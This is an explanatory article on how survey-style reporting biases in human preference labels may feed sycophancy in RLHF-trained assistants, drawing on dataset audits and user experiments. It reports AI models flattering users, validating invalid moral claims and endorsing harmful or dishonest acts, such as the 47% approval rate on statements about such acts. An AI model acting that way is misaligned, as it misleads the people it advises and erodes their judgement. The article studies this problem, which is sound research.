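# Social desirability bias in the human preference data used to train AI assistants

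## Preference labels and the biases survey researchers would look for in them

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude learn partly from people's opinions of their answers. A developer shows someone two answers to the same request, the person picks the better one, and training makes the assistant more likely to give answers like it. Each recorded choice is a preference label, which is a human judgement that one answer is better than another or, when the person sees only one answer, that it is good or bad. Raters are the people a developer recruits, usually for pay, to supply these labels. The whole method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

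A preference label is an answer to a question, and survey researchers have studied for about eighty years what goes wrong when people answer questions. People shade their answers to look good or to spare the feelings of whoever is asking, and some say yes to almost anything. If they do the same when they judge an assistant, the distortion passes into its training. One likely result is sycophancy, in which the assistant agrees with users or praises them when it should correct or qualify what they said. OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 because it flattered users. It is uncertain how much of this behaviour misreported judgements explain, since people may simply like it when someone agrees with them.

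### From a click to a trained assistant

Reinforcement learning normally starts from a reward function, a rule that a designer writes to award points for good behaviour. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) explain that such rules often fail because success is hard to define formally and a system trained on a poor definition will exploit it. Game-playing agents, for example, have learned to leave a game early to avoid losing points. The problem is worse for an assistant, since nobody can write a rule that scores a condolence letter, though most people can compare two of them. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, Lambert lists among the method's core intuitions that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

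Training then runs in three stages. The developer first trains a model on example requests and good replies so that it responds like an assistant. Next, raters compare the model's answers, and the developer uses their labels to train a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a numerical score. Finally, the developer adjusts the assistant so that its answers score higher.

The link between labels and scores is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of answers A and B, the probability that a rater prefers A is

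P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

The probability that a rater prefers A depends only on the gap between the two scores. It is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when A leads by 1, and 88% when A leads by 2. Lambert calls the formula "a useful approximation, not a law of nature". Lambert's *Lecture 2* explains that training the reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded labels as probable as possible. Each label adds a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the rater's choice, and training adjusts the scores to reduce the total. If A leads by 1, the penalty is 0.31 when the rater picks A and 1.31 when the rater picks B.

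Now suppose that 100 raters compare a frank answer with a flattering one, and that in their private judgement they split evenly. The two answers deserve equal scores. But ten of the fifty who think the frank answer better mark the flattering one instead, because frankness feels rude. The record now shows 60 to 40, and the scores that fit it best put the flattering answer ahead by the natural logarithm of 60/40, or about 0.41. Nothing in the data distinguishes those ten labels from the rest. The last stage of training then maximises

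average score − β × (distance from the starting model)

where β sets how heavily the developer penalises the assistant for drifting away from the model it started as. Within that limit, an undeserved 0.41 for flattery attracts the optimisation exactly as a deserved 0.41 would.

Careless errors do less harm than a bias that raters share. If each rater hits the wrong button one time in ten, a true split of 70 to 30 becomes 66 to 34, so the gap narrows but most labels still favour the better answer. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) makes the same distinction. Errors that are independent from rater to rater and centred on the true preference average out as labels accumulate, but a shift that pushes many raters the same way does not. The paper hypothesises that stress among raters causes such a shift and proposes a way to test this, but it does not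 measure the bias. The same arithmetic applies to any shared shift, including one caused by politeness.

People give these labels in different circumstances. Paid raters work through specialist vendors and follow detailed written instructions. Lambert gives the example of a smaller contract, worth about half a million dollars, with deliveries over six weeks. ChatGPT has shown ordinary users two answers side by side and asked them to choose. On Arena, a public site for comparing models, visitors vote between two answers and can declare a tie. Many products put a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down under each answer. Labels that people give during ordinary use, by vote or by thumb, are called user feedback. Developers also train on labels that other AI models produce, and in mathematics an automatic check can replace opinion. Outsiders do not know the exact mix of these sources used to train the latest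 models.

Anthropic's early paid raters marked their choice between two answers on an eight-point scale with no midpoint, and the developers then reduced each mark to a record of which answer the rater preferred. A rater who could hardly decide and chose the more pleasant answer out of politeness therefore counted as much as one who was certain.

### Desirability, courtesy and saying yes

In 1946, the psychologist Lee Cronbach named the general problem the "response set". Messick's encyclopedia entry *Response Sets* defines this as a habit or temporary disposition that leads someone to answer differently than they would if the same content came in another form. The plainest example is acquiescence bias, the tendency to say "agree" or "yes" regardless of the question's content. It appears mainly when respondents don't know the answer or are unsure, and a person who shows it on one occasion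 tends to show it on the next.

Social desirability bias is the shift in a reported answer toward what the respondent thinks others will approve of. The psychologist Allen Edwards brought it to wide attention in 1953. He found that the more desirable a trait sounds, the more people claim it on a personality test. Pedregon, in *The correlation between social desirability and endorsement rate of test items*, describes the correlation in such studies as very high. The correlation is not clear evidence of bias, since people who claim good traits may well have them.

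Crowne and Marlowe (1960), in *A New Scale of Social Desirability Independent of Psychopathology*, objected that Edwards's questionnaire could mistake good health for a wish to look good. Its items came from a clinical inventory of symptoms, so a student who truthfully denied sleeping badly still earned a point for social desirability. Crowne and Marlowe instead wrote 33 true-or-false statements about conduct that everyone approves of but hardly anyone manages, such as never having intensely disliked anybody. The approved answer was "true" for 18 statements and "false" for 15, so a habit of saying yes could not produce a top score. Scores on the new scale correlated only 0.35 with scores on Edwards's.

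They interpreted a high score as a sign of a strong need for approval. Crowne (1983) recalled in *This Week's Citation Classic* that high scorers in later experiments were more conforming, more cautious and easier to persuade than people who described themselves frankly.

Someone who scores high on a social desirability scale might be trying to impress others or might believe every answer. Delroy Paulhus separated the two in 1984, and the Paulhus Lab's *Socially Desirable Responding* traces a line of later questionnaires back to that distinction. Impression management is giving an inflated description of oneself to an audience. Self-deceptive enhancement is also inflated, but Wikipedia's *Social-desirability bias* describes it as honest. Two sample items from UBC Sauder's *Balanced Inventory of Desirable Responding (BIDR)* illustrate the difference. Someone who agrees with "I am a completely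 rational person" probably believes it, while someone who denies ever laughing at a dirty joke probably knows that the denial is false.

Courtesy bias is the shift in an evaluation toward what will please the person or thing that asks for it. It concerns medical researchers because they often question patients about the people who treat them. In *Patients' attitudes towards privacy in a Nepalese public hospital*, 99% of patients said they were satisfied with their privacy. The only interviewer was a junior doctor whom patients may have seen as an authority in the department, and the researchers thought courtesy had probably raised the figure, which was inconsistent with the other answers. *Development and application of a scale for older patients' perceived ageist behavior* surveyed older patients in China about how medical staff treat them, and did so outside clinics and hospitals to avoid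 the same bias. An AI assistant that asks users how it did is in a similar position to the doctor, if people are courteous to software at all.

The form of the question determines which of these biases can affect the labels. Acquiescence has little effect on a choice between answer A and answer B, since neither is a "yes". It has more effect on a thumbs-up rating, or on a form that asks whether an answer was helpful. Messick also reports forced choice as a defence against desirability bias, but it works only where the alternatives are equally desirable, and a frank answer and a flattering one seldom are.

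### When people misreport: Stocké's model

Knowing that people sometimes shade their answers does not tell a developer when to expect it. In 2007 Stocké, in *The Interdependence of Determinants for the Strength and Direction of Social Desirability*, tested a rule for this, which he took from rational-choice theory. Respondents shade an answer when they stand to gain approval by it:

incentive to misreport = need for approval × chance of being observed × difference in desirability between the options

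Need for approval and the chance of being observed each range from 0 to 1. The difference in desirability ranges from −1 to +1, and its sign gives the direction of the bias. Someone with a need for approval of 0.8, a 0.5 chance of being observed and a desirability difference of 0.5 has an incentive of 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.2. The incentive is zero if the person has no chance of being observed, doesn't care what others think, or sees the options as equally desirable.

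Stocké tested this on attitudes toward foreigners in 150 home interviews in a German metropolitan area. To measure what respondents thought others approve of, he first had them imagine a stranger on a train voicing various opinions about foreigners and rate how embarrassing or pleasant that would be for the speaker. Ten items from Crowne and Marlowe's scale measured their need for approval. Much later in the interview, respondents used seven-point scales to answer ten statements about foreigners, for instance that they should go home when unemployment rises. For these statements, the software randomly chose whether the interviewer would keep asking the questions or the respondent would read them from the screen and type the answers while the interviewer sat too far away to see the answers.

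Averaged over all respondents, privacy made almost no difference to the answers. But respondents disagreed about which attitude was socially desirable. Across the ten statements, about 43% of judgements held the friendly attitude to be more desirable, 37% the hostile one, and 20% neither. Stocké found an effect of privacy once he took this disagreement into account. The figures below show how many points his regression predicted answers would move on the seven-point scale when an interviewer asked the questions. A plus sign means friendlier to foreigners.

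| What the respondent thought more desirable | Strong need for approval | Weak need for approval |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly attitude | +0.6 | +0.1 |
| No difference | 0.0 | +0.2 |
| Hostile attitude | −0.5 | +0.3 |

People with a strong need for approval shifted their answers toward whatever they thought others wanted to hear, including hostility. People with a weak need for approval gave the interviewer answers that were only 0.1 to 0.3 points friendlier, regardless of which attitude they thought more desirable.

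The questions about the train could have made respondents wary, so Stocké ran a validation study with 106 new people who were never asked them. Each person was assigned the average beliefs of people with similar education and occupation in the first sample. Answering the interviewer aloud, rather than typing in private, shifted answers by +0.4 in groups that thought friendliness desirable, by −0.5 in groups that thought hostility desirable, and not at all in groups between the two.

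This is decent evidence for the pattern, mainly because the respondents who answered in private were chosen at random. The evidence for its size is weak. The samples were small and local, fewer than 40% of the people approached took part, and the respondents' true attitudes were unknown. Adding the interactions between the factors also raised the share of variance explained only from 23% to 24%.

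The same kind of experiment on preference labels could miss two opposite biases that cancel out. If a developer made labelling anonymous and the average preference for flattering answers didn't change, that wouldn't prove that raters had been candid all along.

In Stocké's study, the people with the least reason to misreport were those with a weak need for approval who typed their answers in private. Within this group, those who thought friendliness more desirable still gave answers 0.7 points friendlier than those who thought hostility more desirable. According to the model, this gap cannot be misreporting. Presumably these people had either adopted the attitudes they thought respectable or come to see their own attitudes as respectable, so more privacy would not have closed the gap.

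### Misreporting and sincere liking

The three factors vary widely among people who label answers. Paid raters have good reason to care about approval, because continued work may depend on it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that such raters work inside managed production systems, with qualification filters, feedback and monitoring, so they are likely to be observed. They also learn from the written instructions which kind of answer a good rater prefers. However, their audience is the vendor and the developer, because the assistant has no influence over whether they keep the job.

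A chat user who presses a thumbs-up is usually alone. The company may store the click, but nobody is there to disapprove, so under the formula the user has little incentive to give a socially desirable rating unless they feel that the assistant is an audience. That feeling is plausible. Stocké assumed that people's sense of privacy matches their actual privacy, but acknowledged that this may not hold, because earlier research had found that bystanders can change people's answers even when the bystanders can't perceive those answers.

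An anonymous voter on a public comparison site has almost no chance of being observed and almost no incentive to misreport their preference, however much they need approval. If these votes still favor flattering answers, the voters' wish to look good is a poor explanation.

Suppose someone shows an assistant a business plan with an obvious flaw. One answer points out the flaw and the other praises the plan. Three raters, Ana, Boris and Carmen, all choose the praise. Ana and Boris think the frank answer is better, but Ana worries that whoever reviews her labels will find her harsh, and Boris doesn't want to snub an assistant that has been friendly. Carmen likes the praise and thinks it is the better answer.

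Ana, Boris and Carmen gave identical labels. Ana's shows social desirability bias and Boris's shows courtesy bias. Both are reporting errors, because what they recorded differs from what they thought. Carmen's label reflects sincere liking, since she accurately reported a real preference for an answer that agrees or praises. A self-deceived rater, who believes she is judging accuracy but is swayed by the compliment, belongs with Carmen for practical purposes because she also records what she thinks. Stocké expressly excludes the wish to protect one's self-image from his formula.

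The usual survey corrections close the gap between what people think and what they report. Privacy might change Ana's label, and replacing the assistant's question with a neutral form might change Boris's. Neither would change Carmen's, because she already reports what she thinks. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) criticise developers for assuming that labels record real preferences. That criticism is fair for Ana and Boris, but Carmen's label does record a real preference, and the assistant still learns to flatter from it. An audit that only counts how often raters reward agreement cannot distinguish these three cases.

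Having someone else judge the answers might help in Carmen's case. Lambert mentions a question, inspired by the AI researcher John Schulman, about whether the person who wrote the request should also label the answers. If the plan is Carmen's own, praise for the plan is praise for her, and a rater with no stake in it would have less reason to enjoy the praise. But a long conversation has to continue from the chosen answer straight away, which is hardly practical if someone else must choose it.

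Social desirability bias favours whatever answer the rater believes the audience approves of, which is not always the pleasant one. Stocké's respondents disagreed about what others would approve of, even on a topic where an outsider might have expected one respectable view. Raters have instructions. Lambert's *Lecture 8* describes those OpenAI released for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, as pages of guidance on ranking answers by how helpful, truthful and harmless they are. Anyone who has absorbed such guidance knows that a good evaluator catches mistakes and distrusts effusive answers. Ordinary manners sometimes encourage the same judgement. Crowne and Marlowe scored "true" as the approved answer to "When I don't know something I don't at all mind admitting it", so a rater who wants to look good might well prefer a cautious assistant to a confident one.

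Suppose Carmen is a rater whose vendor checks her labels against the instructions. She prefers the flattering answer but marks the frank one, which misreports her preference and makes the assistant less sycophantic. If the vendor then promised her anonymity, she could choose the flattering answer instead. For raters like her, private labelling would make the labels more honest but the assistant more flattering.

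## What three public datasets show about rewarding agreement

In 2022 Anthropic published HH-RLHF, a collection of about 169,000 comparisons in which raters chose between two answers. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) used it in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* to test whether raters reward an assistant for agreeing with the user. They sampled 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of the collection and had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, including humor, truthfulness, and agreement with the preferences, biases and beliefs the user had stated or implied.

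Each verdict became a number, φ: +1 if answer A had more of the feature, −1 if answer B did, and 0 if they were alike. A regression then found the weights, α, that best predicted the raters' choices:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with the gap between the two scores written as a weighted sum of named features. The regression was Bayesian, with a prior that kept every weight close to zero except as far as the labels justified moving it. It correctly predicted 71.3% of choices in pairs outside the fitting data. A 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same labels reached about 72%.

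Agreement with the user was one of the best predictors of which answer raters chose. It stayed near the top when Sharma and colleagues left out a sixth of the data at a time or dropped other features, although an authoritative tone was a better predictor in some of these runs. The effect was small, however. No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, so an answer that differed from its rival only in agreeing more would win at most about 56% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of 0.24 in reward-model score. Truthful answers also had an advantage.

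The agreement feature also covers a lot of behaviour that isn't sycophantic, such as matching a user's preferences by providing the vegetarian recipe they asked for. Holding truthfulness constant helps identify sycophancy when the user has a fact wrong, at least to the extent that GPT-4 can detect the error, but not when the user wants praise for a poem. The regression shows that these raters favoured agreement, but not how often the agreement was undeserved.

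### Deserved and undeserved agreement

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tried to tell the two apart in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They work at Meta and audited three datasets: HH-RLHF; Chatbot Arena, a set of votes from the public comparison site; and Community Alignment, which three of the researchers had helped to build.

An AI model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, graded the answers in two steps. It first listed the claims in the user's message and labelled each one as valid, partially valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, value-based or unverifiable. It also noted how open the user seemed to disagreement and how much harm a wrong reply could do. Then it rated the assistant's response to each claim on a seven-point agreeability scale, from 0 (strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation), and used the response and the validity label to decide whether to flag inappropriate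 agreement. For example, if a user asks how vaccines cause autism, a reply that the science is "complex and still debated" would be flagged, even though it never says that the user is right.

To check the flag, three of the researchers labelled 299 answers, first separately and then after discussing the cases where they differed. The grader matched their majority label on 275 answers (92%). In the other 24, the grader flagged inappropriate agreement and the majority did not. The grader also matched the label that five experts had settled on for 92 of 99 further examples.

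The main results depend on the agreeability score, and the evidence for that score is weaker. When two other AI models regraded pairs from HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, any two graders agreed on which answer was more validating, or that neither was, in only 54% to 61% of pairs. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.29 to 0.41. Even so, by every grader's scores, raters favored the more agreeable answer in all three datasets, and this preference was weakest in Community Alignment. If grading errors are unrelated to which answer the rater chose, they make the preference look smaller than it is.

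Bhattacharjee and colleagues drew up to 50,000 examples from each dataset and kept those in which the user made at least one claim. That left 41,783 graded examples. Raters for Community Alignment chose among four answers, so the audit compared the chosen answer with each of the other three. The main measure is

gap = P(preferred answer is more agreeable) − P(preferred answer is less agreeable)

| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equal | Preferred answer less agreeable | Gap |
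|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5% |

Ties were the most common result in all three datasets, and a tie doesn't show whether the rater likes agreement. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the preferences a dataset can measure from those its raters express, and ties limit what it can measure. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won 59% of pairs in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52.5% in Community Alignment. Community Alignment's extra ties therefore explain only a little of its small gap. With as few ties as Chatbot Arena and the same 52.5% win rate, its gap would have been about 2.4%.

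The gaps shrink further when only inappropriate agreement is counted. Preferred answers were flagged for it more often than rejected ones, by 2.3 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment. Raters also tended to reject answers that wrongly contradicted the user. In Chatbot Arena, only the rejected answer contained unwarranted pushback in 6.3% of pairs, and only the preferred answer did in 2.2%. Agreeable answers appeal to raters partly because they avoid this mistake.

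### Where the gaps come from

Splitting the examples by the kind of claim the user made shows large differences between the datasets.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, about facts | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1% | +11.5% | +3.1% |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7% | +19.6% | +3.3% |
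| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |
| Contested, about the nature of AI | +11.1% | +12.1% | −3.2% |
| Unsupported, about the user's own character | too few | too few | −7.7% |

An answer that confirms a true claim is usually the better one, so the gaps for valid claims are not worrying in themselves. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a model trained on many such labels might still learn a broader link between agreement and reward.

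The results for invalid moral claims are more worrying. The moral category covers cases like a tenant whose landlord ignored mould for six months, and who plans to ruin the landlord's ratings from several fake accounts. A good answer acknowledges that the tenant's anger is fair but says that the plan is fraud. When the user's moral claim was invalid, voters on Chatbot Arena leaned toward the more agreeable answer by 23.4%, the largest gap in the table. In Community Alignment, people leaned slightly toward the less agreeable answer.

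The −2.3% could easily have come out positive by chance. The audit reported any slice with more than 100 comparisons, and in a slice of 100 where half are ties, the standard error of the gap is about 7 points. The 23.4% is harder to attribute to chance. Community Alignment's raters also did not always resist undeserved agreement. Among the American raters, the gap for invalid factual claims was +10.1%, based on 375 comparisons.

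The gap also varied with the user's openness to disagreement, which the grader rated as low when users sounded defensive or wanted validation and high when they invited criticism. In Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers to their own prompts, the gap for valid claims was 21.8% with low openness and 13.4% with high openness. The other two datasets showed the same pattern. When Chatbot Arena users invited criticism and were wrong, the gap was −3.5%, meaning they slightly favored the answer that challenged them more.

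Higher stakes had no consistent effect. As the potential harm from wrongly agreeing rose from low to high, the gap grew from 7.8% to 16.3% in Chatbot Arena, fell from 12.5% to 2.9% in HH-RLHF, and barely changed in Community Alignment, from 1.0% to 1.8%. The results might differ because people with a real decision to make want reassurance, while paid raters imagining the same decision can be strict. But the datasets also cover different topics. About 92% of the HH-RLHF examples contained a factual claim and 13% a claim about the user's character, compared with 59% and 37% in Community Alignment.

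### Tone and substance in advice

Many questions people ask an assistant have no correct answer, so *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured how much answers protect the user's "face", the sociologist Erving Goffman's term for the self-image a person tries to maintain around others. On 3,027 requests for personal advice, AI models offered emotional validation in 76% of their answers, compared with 22% for people.

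They then looked for the same habits in preference data, using 1,404 advice requests from three datasets. Preferred answers had a softer tone than rejected ones, with more emotional validation and more indirect language, such as hedged suggestions. But they were not detectably more likely to accept a user's questionable premise or to recommend coping with a situation that called for change. One of the three datasets, UltraFeedback, was labeled by an AI model, so human taste cannot explain the whole result. The later version of the work, *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026), extended the comparison to four datasets. Bhattacharjee and colleagues report that it found significantly more social sycophancy in preferred than in rejected answers, but that the differences were small.

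Small differences are partly to be expected when most answers already validate the user. If a model validates the user 76% of the time and gives two answers to each request, only one of the two will validate the user in at most about 36% of pairs. In the other pairs, the rater cannot choose a more or less validating answer.

None of these comparisons shows that the labels made any assistant sycophantic. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train a model on the human labels they audited; their one training experiment used AI judges. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy tests on each of three small open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. Before preference training, the models already scored at least 92% as high as they did afterward. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine cases, by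 4.2 percentage points on average. Most of the sycophancy in these models came from earlier stages, when they learned from ordinary text and example replies. Commercial assistants go through different and often heavier preference training, so the result may not apply to them.

### Who supplied the labels

Only 115 crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, labeled HH-RLHF. According to Bhattacharjee and colleagues, they were asked to choose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request themselves. Chatbot Arena's labels come from users who brought their own questions to an open website, where the two answers they compared usually came from different models.

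*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) presents Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. A labelling company paid the raters $28 to $90 an hour, depending on country and education. The dataset's purpose was to record how people's values differ, and the choice of answers reflected this. Llama 3.3 wrote all four candidate answers. For the opening request, it wrote three together, under an instruction to represent diverse values, and a fourth in its default style. One answer to a grieving user might mention faith while another stays secular. Such answers differ in values but may be equally supportive, which would help explain why 70% of the comparisons were ties.

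The requests may also have offered fewer occasions for disagreement. Raters wrote some of them, but Zhang and colleagues supplied another 1,146, drafted by a model they had told to avoid subjects including politics, misinformation and mental health.

The raters' instructions addressed social desirability bias directly, though they didn't use the term. They told raters to give only their personal opinion and added, "Do not consider what you think the company or others might value." They also asked for honesty and said that nobody would be able to trace the data back to an individual.

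The raters worked under close supervision. Everyone completed ten training tasks and explained each choice in writing. After that, they had to justify 28% of their choices, and auditors checked samples of these explanations. The project removed more than 350 people who failed repeated checks. The labels may have been anonymous to the public, but the people running the project could connect each label to the rater who gave it.

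### Two readings of a gap near zero

The Chatbot Arena votes are the easiest to interpret because voters favoured agreement even though they were anonymous and had little to gain by misreporting their preferences. Courtesy toward the software explains little of this, because a vote for one assistant is a vote against another. Most of the gap probably exists because voters sincerely liked agreement, though some honest mistakes about which claims are true probably contributed. Sharma and colleagues found such mistakes when they showed crowdworkers answers to misconceptions that somebody else supposedly held. The crowdworkers sometimes chose the persuasive wrong answer, and did so more often for harder misconceptions.

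In HH-RLHF, the more agreeable answer won 59% of untied pairs, the same share as among anonymous voters. That share might have been higher if the paid raters had been choosing agreeable answers to please an employer. The topics differ too much for a proper test, but the comparison doesn't suggest that payment or supervision increased the reward for agreement.

Community Alignment is the hardest of the three datasets to interpret. Its raters may not much like flattery, or they may like it about as much as Chatbot Arena's voters do but have given the answer they thought a thoughtful rater should give. The second explanation is plausible under Stocké's formula, because the raters needed the work, someone might read their reasons, and the options differed in how respectable they would look on paper. It is awkward to write "I chose this one because it agreed with me". Zhang and colleagues quote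 one rater who praised an answer for its "measured advice". The praise may have been sincere, but it is also what an auditor would be glad to read.

When the user's claim was a valid fact, American raters preferred the more agreeable answer in 59% of untied comparisons, just as in the other two datasets. When the user made a contested claim about their own character, the raters preferred the more agreeable answer in only 37%. They might choose this way because they dislike undeserved praise or because they want to appear to dislike it.

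A little algebra shows why more labels of the same kind wouldn't settle the matter. Leave out the ties, and let p be the share of comparisons in which the rater privately prefers the more agreeable answer. Let f be the fraction of those in which the rater marks the franker answer anyway, and g the fraction of the remaining comparisons in which a rater who prefers the franker answer marks the agreeable one. The recorded share for the agreeable answer, m, is then

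m = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)g

In Community Alignment, m is 52.5%, but the equation has three unknowns, so m alone doesn't determine the true share of private preferences that favour the agreeable answer. That share could be 52.5% if everyone reported honestly. It could be 59%, as in Chatbot Arena, if raters hid their preference for the agreeable answer 11% of the time. It could also be 45% if raters who preferred the franker answer marked the agreeable one out of politeness about 14% of the time.

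Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge that the three ways of collecting labels may put raters in different roles. They still suggest that representative groups of raters and more varied answers could better capture people's preferences against inappropriate validation. That may be right, but it assumes that the preferences in Community Alignment are real. If supervision produced them, a developer who recruited the same mix of people but let them label in private would get a different result.

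To test whether supervision affects how often raters choose agreeable answers, researchers would have to vary the supervision while keeping the answers the same. Community Alignment already contains 2,582 requests that at least ten people judged, along with the candidate answers. Researchers could show these to new raters and tell a randomly chosen half that an auditor would read their reasons, while the other half answered anonymously. If the anonymous group chose agreeable answers more often, the difference would measure how much supervision had suppressed that choice. Researchers should also ask raters which answer they think the developer would approve of, in case shifts in opposite directions cancel out, as they did in Stocké's interviews.

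The existing labels might allow a rougher test, because raters had to explain only some of their choices. If the project picked those tasks at random, and raters knew before choosing that they would have to explain themselves, comparing the explained and unexplained choices would show whether having to give a reason made raters less willing to choose the agreeable answer. This comparison would not measure the effect of supervision as a whole, since raters knew throughout that auditors were checking their work.

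## Experiments in which people rate flattering answers

The answers in the public datasets differed in many ways, so the audits could not isolate the effect of agreement. Experiments come closer to isolating it, because the researcher controls how far the assistant sides with the user and randomly assigns participants to each version.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues ran three such experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States, reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, March 2026). They first measured how often AI models side with people who describe something they have done or plan to do.

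### Approval against disapproval

They gave 11,587 prompts to 11 models. An earlier version of the paper, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), lists them: GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Gemini 1.5 Flash and seven open models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen. The main measure was

endorsement rate = replies that approve of the action / (replies that approve + replies that disapprove)

Most replies did neither and were excluded. On the 3,027 requests for advice, the median model gave only 885 replies that counted.

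Human advisers, mostly Reddit commenters and newspaper columnists, endorsed the action in 39% of the advice requests. The models' average was 48% higher, which seems to mean percentage points and would put it at about 87%. The second set was 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Cheng and colleagues chose only posts whose authors the community had faulted, so the human rate was zero by design, while the models sided with the author in 51% of the posts. On 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document, the models approved in 47% of the replies that counted.

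Simanaitis (2026), in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, quotes a letter to *Science* in which Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University objects to using strangers on Reddit as the human baseline, because those strangers have no relationship to protect and people talking face to face are often sycophantic too. In their reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Cheng and colleagues accept that no single baseline is right, because people use an assistant as adviser, editor and neutral outsider at once. They defend the comparison with disinterested strangers by arguing that many users expect an assistant to be neutral. It remains unknown whether a friend would flatter as much as the models did.

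In the first two experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts taken from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the community that they were in the wrong. One experiment also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the other varied whether participants believed a person or an AI had written it. In the third experiment, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. The figures show how much higher or lower participants scored after sycophantic advice, on seven-point scales (0 to 7 for trust).

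| Outcome | Imagined conflict, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, source varied (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the advice | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in its competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in its integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
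| Likelihood of using it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

In the live chats, sycophantic advice made people feel about 25% more in the right and 10% less willing to make amends, yet 13% more likely to come back. Making amends meant apologising, doing something to improve the situation or changing one's own behaviour. When participants wrote messages to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those given critical advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those given sycophantic advice.

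The ratings look sincere. Participants gave them on a researcher's survey form, each saw only one version of the advice, and nobody stood to gain by praising the chatbot. Someone who wanted to look good would have had more reason to hide a taste for flattery than to fake one. But many did not recognise the advice as flattery, and often called the sycophantic chatbot "objective", "fair" or "honest". They accurately reported a favourable opinion that was based on a mistake.

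In the live chats, the gap in ratings may reflect participants' dislike of condemnation as much as their enjoyment of praise. One chatbot was instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". There was no neutral version, partly because participants often took neutral replies as approval. Some of the dislike was probably fair, since the second chatbot was told to disapprove regardless of what the participant had done, and the conflicts were ambiguous, so the participant may well have been right.

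### When the assistant is already agreeable

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested whether people want more sycophancy than assistants already provide. Their 1,510 American participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, which included sharing money with a stranger, investing, estimating a tax bill and rating support for a policy. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then either decided alone, talked to an ordinary chatbot for a few minutes, or talked to one with an added instruction to help them "feel confident in the way they're leaning".

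To measure sycophancy, Conlon and Schwardmann listed 201 considerations that favoured one choice or another and had an AI model record which of them the chatbot raised. The same model rated the chatbot's agreement and flattery on nine-point scales. Research assistants rated a random subset of the conversations, and their ratings correlated strongly with the model's. Of the considerations the ordinary chatbot raised, 62% supported the participant's leaning, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic chatbot.

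The ordinary chatbot brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, whereas taking such one-sided advice at face value should have pushed them further apart. Among participants who decided alone, the two groups' average choices were 1.03 standard deviations apart. The ordinary chatbot moved the groups toward each other by 0.113 and 0.103 standard deviations, narrowing the gap by 0.216, or about a fifth. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann had asked for predictions, 82% expected the gap to grow. With the more sycophantic chatbot, the gap was about the same as without advice. The ordinary chatbot also improved accuracy on tasks with a correct answer, probably because even slanted advice contained useful information.

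On five-point scales, participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable. After each conversation, they chose whether to use the same chatbot or a different one in a later conversation, and the choice took effect for a randomly selected 1% of participants. About 65% chose the same chatbot. The added sycophancy lowered that share by 1.5 percentage points, a difference that chance could plausibly explain. Replacing GPT-4o with the newer GPT-5.2 raised the share by more than 5 points, so this measure could detect when people preferred a chatbot.

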